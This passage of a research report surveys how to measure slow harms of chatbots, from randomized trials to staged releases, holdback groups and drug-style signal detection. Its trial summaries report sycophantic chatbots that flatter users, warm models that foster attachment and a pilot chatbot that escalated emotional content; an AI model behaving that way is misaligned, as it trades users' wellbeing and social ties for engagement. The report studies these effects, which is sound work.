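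People who discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) at the end of the month than people who debated policy. To see whether this was a harm or a missed benefit, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The policy group was better off than these people, and the emotions group was about the same. This suggests a missed benefit, though the comparison wasn't randomized. The paper reports the benefit of debating policy as 0.09 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The interval isn't centred on the estimate, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

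Across the five doses, attachment and engagement both peaked at a moderate dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, so a trial of only the warmest and coldest versions would have underestimated how attached people can get. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28.

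With a curve like this, a developer could score a new model's warmth automatically and estimate how attached users would become, without running another month-long trial. This assumes that equally warm models have equal effects. A newer model with the same warmth score as Llama 3.1 might be more persuasive, or better at remembering what its user cares about. An occasional trial with a new model would test the assumption.

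### Sycophancy over three weeks

A three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives. The trial had 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions, each group with a different chatbot (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and the fourth had no assigned chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where sycophancy can do more damage than in ordinary use. But the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations, which may have made them less influential than a product with memory.

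The trial had four primary outcomes, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed detectably on only one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to take personal problems to it rather than to friends and family (by 0.19 standard deviations). The groups did not differ detectably in how well they felt other people understood them, in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

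The drop in social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to examine but had not made a main test. Average satisfaction was 5.51 on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. With about 341 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.21 SD.

An effect this close to the detection limit could easily be an overestimate. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a trial of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and the detected effects would average about 0.20 SD, which is what Ibrahim and colleagues found. A true effect of 0.20 SD fits the result just as well. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35 SD.

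The trial's null results need the same caution. The researchers found no difference in the time people spent with others, and concluded that sycophancy had changed how people felt rather than what they did. But the data are also consistent with a fall of about 0.1 SD in social time. To detect such a fall reliably, a repeat of the trial would need about 1,600 people per group, which is 6,400 for all four groups or 3,200 for only the sycophantic and neutral groups.

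The researchers measured social satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot answered questionnaires only at the start and the end. The researchers could therefore show that social satisfaction was lower among people using a sycophantic chatbot than among those using a neutral one, but not whether either chatbot was worse than having none.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

The most direct way to find out how daily AI users would fare without AI is to have them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

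Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. They also interacted with more people in person (by 0.18 SD). Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely. Their mood and general well-being did not detectably improve.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described turning to other people instead, for example by asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. If ChatGPT normally displaces such contact, that is an indirect harm that grading its recipes would not detect.

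The result is far from certain. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD. Repeated questionnaires made it more precise than planned, but not quite precise enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD reliably. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those told to give up AI may have made a special effort to see people.

Uneven dropout is another concern, since 26% of the comparison group left before the final survey but only 14% of the other group did. For this to have produced the whole 0.10 SD effect, the loneliness of the extra people who left would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference between them could account for part of the result.

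The benefit was no greater for people who had used AI for more minutes a day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use caused the loneliness in the MIT trial. The benefit was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer. This could mean the effects build up over months or years, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

Another new experiment, described in a working paper by Louis Fréget and two colleagues, points in the same direction. Fortune (2026), which calls it one of the largest causal tests of whether chatbots relieve loneliness, reports that meals eaten alone increased and time spent in person with friends and family fell. Fréget suggested that talking to AI may prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out.

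In an earlier trial, Guingrich and Graziano (2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. They found no overall effect on people's social lives, but a trial of this size would miss an effect of 0.10 SD about nine times in ten.

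Guingrich and Graziano instead emphasise that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so this isn't evidence of harm. The study also didn't randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed. People keen to find a friend in it may have been quicker both to see it as humanlike and to believe it had affected them.

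### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of chatbots designed for therapy have mostly found benefits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In these studies, symptoms of depression consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, students used Woebot for two weeks. Their depression improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only written information.

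Woebot originally worked from scripts. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers developed. *The Digital Mirror* describes how Heinz and colleagues compared a month of treatment with a waiting list in 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Symptoms fell by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations more with Therabot, an effect several times larger than any of the harms in the trials of general chatbots.

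These findings are compatible. People with depression have more room to improve than the average adult, and Therabot is meant to treat them, whereas a general chatbot mostly answers whatever people ask. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they have received nothing, and some may put off looking for other help.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind trial in which 160 adults used either a version of Woebot with generative AI or the older, scripted version for two weeks. Blinding was possible because both groups used a chatbot, and comparing the two versions isolated the effect of generative AI. But there was no follow-up after the two weeks, and with 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 SD or more.

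In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires only. This design would suit a developer of a general chatbot because it can, in principle, show both whether ChatGPT is better than no chatbot and whether a specialised chatbot is better than ChatGPT. With about 62 people per group, though, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 SD or more.

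*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on a Chinese study of severely lonely students, whose loneliness fell after one, three and five months of using Replika. The Replika users improved more than the other students, which matters because people who join a study when they are unusually lonely tend to become less lonely anyway.

There are more randomized trials of therapy chatbots than of companion chatbots, according to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field. One likely reason is that companies need trials to show that a treatment works but can launch a companion app without any. Researchers have documented dependence and social withdrawal in some groups of companion users, but have not measured how much of either the apps cause across the population.

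### Size, length and dropout

The table compares the trials whose length and design are clear. The last column gives the smallest difference between two groups that each trial could detect with 80% power, calculated with Lehr's formula. The formula doesn't account for the precision gained by measuring people beforehand or repeatedly.

| Trial | People | Length | Main comparison | Outcomes | Detectable difference |
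|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Appeal, attachment, emotional and social health | 0.14 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Preference for AI advice, social satisfaction | 0.21 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice | Loneliness, social contact, dependence | 0.22 SD |
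| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness, social contact | 0.22 SD |
| Therabot trial | 210 | 4 weeks | Therabot or waiting list | Symptoms of mental illness | 0.39 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health | 0.41 SD |
| Woebot trial | 160 | 2 weeks | Generative or scripted Woebot | Safety, user experience | 0.44 SD |

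None of these trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD. The small trials can still be useful for testing treatments, where doctors hope for large effects, but they are much less useful for ruling out harm.

Dropout varied between trials. Kirk and colleagues lost only 9% of the people who had at least one conversation, perhaps because they paid bonuses for completing each week and let people miss one session a week. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16% of the people with chatbots and 10% of those without.

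The MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only the 981 who completed it. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, for example, or who sent fewer than 10 messages per session on average. Someone who stopped using the chatbot because it made them miserable would be missing from the results, as would someone who got bored.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Those in the MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Those in the trial of warmth had 20 conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour a day would reach these totals within four days. A null result from such trials is therefore reassuring about light use, but it provides little evidence about the heavy users people worry about most.

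### What repeated use reveals

Weeks of use can reveal effects that are absent after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues tested this with a second group of 1,506 people, who had a single session with the chatbot and, about a month later, answered questions. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on this group's interest in AI companionship or belief that AI is conscious. Among people who talked with the chatbot for a month, warmer versions raised interest in companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 and belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points.

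This is suggestive, but the two groups differed in more than the number of conversations. The researchers recruited them from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to them. One group answered the questions a month after its only conversation, while the other answered them right after its last. Perhaps the effects of 20 conversations would also have faded a month later. A better-controlled trial would randomly assign people to one conversation or 20, then question everyone right after their last conversation and again a month later.

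*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial from Google DeepMind, has a similar weakness. In it, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, their answers to a personal survey, or neither. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it varied more with repeated use than with personalisation. But only personalisation was assigned at random. Everyone had five conversations, so some of the change over time could have come from the different topics each day or from growing used to the questionnaires.

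Long trials can also differ in how people's reactions change over time. In the warmth trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot over the month, especially with the warmer versions, but in the sycophancy trial, people felt more understood from week to week, especially with the sycophantic version. The difference may come from the models or the topics, since half the people in the warmth trial debated policy. Either way, a developer can't assume that a new product's appeal will wear off.

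### People and harms outside the trials

The trials of general chatbots in the table recruited adults, mostly through websites that pay people to take part in research. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, but their trial had no participants under 18. None of these trials specifically recruited people in crisis. Zhao and colleagues also excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, which probably removed some of the people most attached to it.

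Mitchell and colleagues note that participants who know their conversations are being recorded may not use a chatbot as they would at home. A schedule also prevents the changes in use that might matter most. A trial that asks for one short conversation each weekday may never show that someone's use would have grown from five minutes a day to three hours.

Ethical safeguards can make the product tested in a trial safer than the one on the market. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They rightly changed its instructions before the main trial, but this meant the trial could not measure how the original behaviour would have affected people over five days. A developer that makes such a change during testing should keep it in the released product, because otherwise the results won't apply.

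A trial with 2,000 people is also far too small to rule out rare crises. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people used it only to report technical problems. Even if this meant that nobody was seriously harmed, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% over the month, or 750,000 people among 500 million users.

Longer studies exist, but they usually lack random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year without randomly assigning chatbot use. People who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots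 more.

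## Staged releases and groups kept on the old version

Few trials of chatbots have had more than 2,000 participants, but a popular product can reach millions of people on its release day. If the developer releases it in stages and chooses at random who gets it first, the release becomes a very large randomized trial. The developer can also stop the release before the product reaches everyone else.

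### Random early access

In the simplest staged release, the developer gives the new version to a random 5% of users and compares them with the rest, who still have the old one. OpenAI's A/B test before the GPT-4o update was a small version of this. The same design can detect loneliness or lost sleep if the developer measures those outcomes as well as ratings.

A staged release can reveal only harms that appear while most people are still waiting for the new version, and developers usually want to finish a release within days or weeks. If some users become dependent on the system in the fourth month, no one is left on the old version to compare them with. The comparison also weakens if people who are waiting get the new version through a second account or use a similar rival product.

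### Holding some users back

To catch slower harms, a developer can release the new version to almost everyone but keep a random few users, called the holdback group, on the old one for months. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep some users out of all their experiments, which lets them measure the combined effect of many changes over the longer term.

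Suppose a developer with 10 million users holds back 5% of them for six months. That leaves 500,000 people on the old version and 9.5 million on the new one. For groups of unequal size, the smallest effect that the developer has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{500{,}000} + \frac{1}{9{,}500{,}000}} \approx 0.004 \text{ SD}.$$

The table applies the same reasoning to other outcomes. It assumes that 25,000 people in each group answer a questionnaire.

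| Outcome over six months | Source of data | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes of use | The company's logs | 0.004 SD |
| Average loneliness | Questionnaire | 0.025 SD |
| An emergency that normally affects 1 in 1,000 people | Health records for all 10 million | A rise of about 13% |
| An emergency that normally affects 1 in 100,000 people | Health records for all 10 million | Roughly a tripling |

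The rarest event is hard to detect because the developer would expect only about five cases in the holdback group.

The company already collects usage data, so using them costs almost nothing. But the data don't show whether a user has lost friends, and they end when someone leaves the product, even if the person left because it was harming them. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects from platform data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

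To measure outcomes in people's lives, the developer needs questionnaires or records held by others, such as hospital admissions or school grades. With questionnaires, uneven dropout between the groups could easily create a bias of 0.025 standard deviations. Linked records also cover people who have stopped using the product, but linking them usually requires their permission. If only 25,000 people in each group agreed, the rate of the 1-in-1,000 emergency would have to roughly double for the developer to detect the change reliably.

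A holdback group also detects harm only after most users have been exposed to it. If the new version caused the 13% rise in emergencies, about 1,200 more people would have one during the six months. Giving the new version to 500,000 people and keeping it from the other 9.5 million would measure the effect about as precisely and cause only about 65 additional emergencies. But nearly everyone would then wait six months for a version that is probably harmless. A reasonable compromise is to expand early access gradually, look for acute harms at each stage, and then keep a small holdback group to detect slower ones.

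Holdback groups become harder to interpret as they age. After six months the old version may be several updates behind, so a difference between the groups shows that the updates together did harm but not which one was responsible. Some people in the holdback group will also have switched to a rival because they were tired of waiting for the new version.

### How Google measured slow learning

An effect can change over months because users learn. In the short run, showing more advertisements brings more clicks, but people who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this.

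Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra advertisements raise clicks by 10% at first, but after three months users have learned to ignore advertisements and are 12% less likely to click on any given one. Total clicks are then $1.10 \times 0.88 \approx 0.97$ of their original level, so a change that looked profitable now loses money. Running the A/B test for longer would not measure this learning reliably, because the immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the system. At Google, these variations could be larger than the effect of the learning.

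Google solved this by showing both groups the same advertisements at the end of the test. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier in the test. This final period is called a post-period. Its disadvantage is that it gives results only when the test is over.

To track the learning as it happened, Google added a second group that saw the extra advertisements for only one day, chosen at random each day from a large pool of users who normally saw the usual number. On any given day, the two groups saw the same thing but had different histories, so the difference between them measured what the long-term group had learned.

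Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes in this way. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve that was roughly

$$L(1 - e^{-rt}),$$

where $L$ is the final effect, $t$ is time and $r$ is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on drove the change. The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years.

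A chatbot developer could use the same design to study skills. After six months, it could ask long-term users and people from the holdback group to do the same task without the chatbot. It would need broader measurements than Google's, which covered only behaviour on Google's own pages. The common learning speed may not carry over, since losing a skill or a friend is quite different from learning to ignore an advertisement.

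### Releasing to hospitals or countries

When one person's use affects others, the developer can release the product to whole schools, firms or regions in random order. Comparing those that have the product with those still waiting for it captures harms to non-users as well as users, as long as the harms stay within each school, firm or region.

Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied a release of this kind. The AI system marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 42 randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities in the United States received the system and 97 others served as controls. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies,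 having the system significantly increased the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

The number of places matters more than the number of people. The study averaged about 2,400 colonoscopies per facility. If the correlation between results within a facility were only 0.02, the 334,000 colonoscopies would provide about as much information as 6,800 independent ones. Regional releases involve even fewer places, which *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) gives as the reason geographic tests in traditional media often had low statistical power.

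Companies sometimes release a product by region without choosing the regions at random. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Change.org fully launched the tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia, so the researchers could compare changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia.

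The tool made the median petition 49% longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Doshi and Hauser found a similar loss of variety in short stories. Independent raters judged petitions produced with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3).

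When the main comparison is a single country, a local event there can distort the result. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, less than two weeks after the comparison began, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison, so the referendum is less likely to explain the result.

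### Encouraging a random group

A developer can't withhold a chatbot that is already free to everyone, but it can encourage a random group to use it more, for example with reminders or a free subscription. Researchers then compare the whole encouraged group, including people who ignored the encouragement, with the group that got none. Comparing only the people who responded would bring confounding back.

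Suppose encouragement raises the share of people who use a chatbot from 30% to 40%, and the encouraged group ends up 0.01 SD lonelier. If encouragement affects loneliness only through use, the effect of use is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.40 - 0.30} = 0.1 \text{ SD}.$$

This estimate applies only to people who use the chatbot because of the encouragement, who may differ from its keenest users. It also requires about 160,000 people per group, compared with 1,600 for a trial that could fully control who used the chatbot. It fails if the encouragement affects people directly, for example if a free gift makes them happier.

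The change in use also has to be measured accurately, because an error there causes an error in the estimate. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which paid people to give up AI for two weeks, shows how difficult this can be. Two weeks after the experiment ended, these people reported spending much less time on AI than the comparison group (by 0.43 SD). Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference in time was only 0.11 SD and not significant.

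### Checking the results every day

Developers will want to check a release's results daily so they can stop it if the new version seems harmful. But if they apply the usual 5% threshold every day for six months, a harmless version has about a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm. With weekly checks, the chance is about 27%. The measured difference fluctuates by chance, and each extra check is another opportunity to find it past the threshold.

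Sequential tests keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. For five evenly spaced checks, one common version requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. Another requires extremely strong evidence at the first check, but relaxes the threshold to about 0.04 by the last.

Vaccine researchers in the United States have used a sequential test designed for frequent checks of health records. They compare the number of cases so far, $c$, with the number they would expect if the vaccine were harmless, $\mu$. When $c$ is larger, they calculate

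$$c \ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c - \mu)$$

and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how long they plan to keep checking.

Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot to 500,000 of its 10 million users and watches for an emergency that normally affects 1 in 50,000 people every six months. It would expect 5 cases after three months and 10 after six. For monitoring that ends at 10 expected cases, the alarm threshold is about 3.47. Twelve cases after three months would give a test statistic of 3.51 and set off the alarm, while 11 would not. An ordinary one-sided test run only once would flag 10 cases. The expected number is fairly reliable because it can be estimated from the other 9.5 million users, about 95 of whom would have the same emergency in those three months.

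An alarm should lead to an investigation and perhaps a pause. The developer shouldn't assume the harm is as large as measured, because tests that stop when a result is extreme tend to overestimate it. The developer also shouldn't end the comparison early even if the results look good, since slower harms may not have appeared yet.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that developers and auditors should continuously monitor AI systems for violations of specified limits. They point out that people must first agree on the limits. In a dispute over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, journalists and its developer reached opposite conclusions because they used different definitions of fairness. A developer should therefore set its limits before release.

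### When a model disappears or changes

Companies and governments also create comparisons by accident, as Facebook did when it opened to different colleges at different times. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether a better model helps programmers finish more work.

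Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. The share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The design is strong because users didn't choose when to lose the model and access later returned. To produce the same pattern, a coincidental change would have had to affect only Fable 5 users and begin and end with the suspension.

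The outcome measure is weaker because projects had accepted about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of changes from the study, developers had also approved 95% themselves. The study measured productivity rather than harm, and three days of access would be too short to cause most slow harms.

Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, comparing the same 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after. Acceptance changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The upgrades provide weaker evidence than the suspension because developers chose whether to switch. One upgrade also coincided with a fault in Anthropic's coding tool that affected both the old and new models, and someone making a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have blamed the new model for it.

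A government ban can also provide a comparison. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, with developers in France or Portugal. Such comparisons depend on the groups having followed parallel trends beforehand, and sometimes they haven't. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares communities where people ask for facts with communities where they seek support. Trends in these communities were already diverging before ChatGPT's launch, at rates close to the effects under study, so a simple comparison could have attributed an existing trend to AI.

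The retirement of GPT-4o might have shown how losing a familiar chatbot affects people. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, but users protested, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The people who kept access were those willing to pay, and they were probably more attached to it than those who lost it.

Most research on the withdrawal of GPT-4o has examined other questions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses users' protests, many of them about work processes built around GPT-4o. People who post complaints aren't typical users, and their posts can't show whether anyone became lonelier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares generations of GPT models, notes that no published study had tested the claims behind the protests. Even a good study of the withdrawal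 would need careful interpretation, because users can be distressed at losing a chatbot that did them no harm.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known natural experiment on AI and professional skill took place in four Polish clinics that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The clinics were taking part in a randomized trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

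Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those also done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

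The trial randomised which days had AI but not which patients came before or after its introduction, so other changes could have affected this comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible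 explanation.

After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI beforehand. This is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone, since earlier trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues think those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI. But a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the figures, since it would lower detection both with and without AI.

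If the loss was real, it may also have involved mostly less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although there were too few to rule out a meaningful fall.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result differently. They argued that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors redirect their attention to other parts, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

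Later evidence is mixed. A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues in Japan, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving on colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomized either. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients probably explain why the group examined without AI had more invasive cancers. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

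A release like the one at the Veterans facilities could give a clearer answer. After a year, the 42 facilities with AI could switch it off on randomly chosen days, and researchers could compare detection on those days with detection at the 97 facilities that never had the AI. Patients and workloads would then differ between the groups only by chance.

### Consent

Companies rarely ask users before including them in an A/B test. In 2012 Facebook reduced the number of cheerful or gloomy posts in the feeds of 689,003 people for a week, to see whether this affected the mood of their own posts. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, but when the results came out in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked the users first.

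Some objections to experiments that randomly assign users to a new or old version would apply even more strongly to an ordinary release, which exposes everyone to the change and leaves nobody for comparison. This argument can defend a company that randomly assigns a version it would otherwise have given to all its users, but not one that makes a product worse just to see what happens or keeps people on an old model it knows to be dangerous. If a developer learns that its chatbot encourages self-harm, it should fix both versions, even if this spoils the experiment.

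It is easier to ask for consent to a questionnaire or a link to medical records than to the release itself, because people who agree to join a holdback group may differ from those who refuse. Asking for consent is even harder when a whole school gets a product, because pupils who decline to use a chatbot still can't opt out of its effects on their friends.

The ethics approval for the Polish trial waived the need for patients to consent to having AI switched on or off, because the device was already approved and minimally invasive, and colonoscopy with or without AI was routine care. That was reasonable at the time. But if doctors find fewer adenomas without AI once they are used to having it, as the study's main finding suggests, patients who came on the days without AI received worse care than they would have before the trial began.

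## Case reports, incident databases and usage records

Once every user has the new version of a product, the developer no longer has a comparison group. It still has complaints, news coverage and usage records. Drug regulators have worked with similar evidence for decades and have learned to be careful about what many reports together can prove.

### How drug regulators turn reports into a signal

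A doctor or patient who suspects that a medicine caused a problem can send a spontaneous report to a regulator. The report describes an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens to someone taking a drug. The FDA distinguishes this from an adverse reaction, which is an event that the drug caused. If a man has a heart attack a week after starting a painkiller, a report of it establishes that he had the heart attack but not that the painkiller caused it.

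Regulators therefore look for patterns across many reports. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't calculate how often its users experience an event. Instead, they compare the drug's reports with the reports for all other drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, illustrates this comparison with nausea.

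| | Reports of nausea | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that concern nausea, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{15/100}{5{,}000/100{,}000} = 3.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 4.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is 21. They applied these criteria to 15 new drugs in the UK and got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about,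 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The high share of known reactions suggests that the method can find real ones, but it doesn't show how many harms the method missed.

A PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of nausea. The 100 reports could come from a thousand patients taking the drug or from ten million, and the FDA warns that reports cannot establish how often an event occurs. Most events also go unreported. OpenVigil's *Cave-at document*, which accompanies software for analysing such data, cites estimates that only 1% to 10% reach a regulator.

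If people under-report every event to the same degree, the ratio stays the same. Publicity can change it by affecting reports of some events more than others. Suppose nausea accounts for 5 of a drug's 100 reports, the same share as for other drugs, and then a newspaper story prompts ten more patients to report nausea they would otherwise have ignored. The drug now has 15 reports of nausea out of 110, and its PRR rises from 1 to 2.7. That meets all the criteria for a signal, although the drug is no more harmful than before. Publicity can also hide a signal. If a scare about another medicine raises nausea from 5% to 10% of the reports for all other drugs, the PRR in the table falls from 3 to 1.5 and no longer counts as a signal.

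A regulator could collect reports about chatbots in the same way. If delusions made up an unusually large share of the complaints about one chatbot, the PRR might reveal it. But if all chatbots made people lonelier to the same degree, none would stand out, and few people would file a report about seeing less of their friends.

### Comparing people with themselves

When regulators have a signal, they need a proper study to test it. One quick design is the self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s to study vaccines. It includes only people who had the event, and compares how often it happened while they were exposed and while they weren't.

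Suppose 100 people each had a psychiatric emergency last year, and each used a companion chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If the chatbot made no difference, about 25 of the emergencies would fall in the months of heavy use. If 40 did, the rate in those months was

$$\frac{40/3}{60/9} = 2$$

times the rate in the other nine. Each person serves as their own comparison, so genes, childhood and anything else that stays constant over the year can't confound the result. The researchers also don't need to find any non-users.

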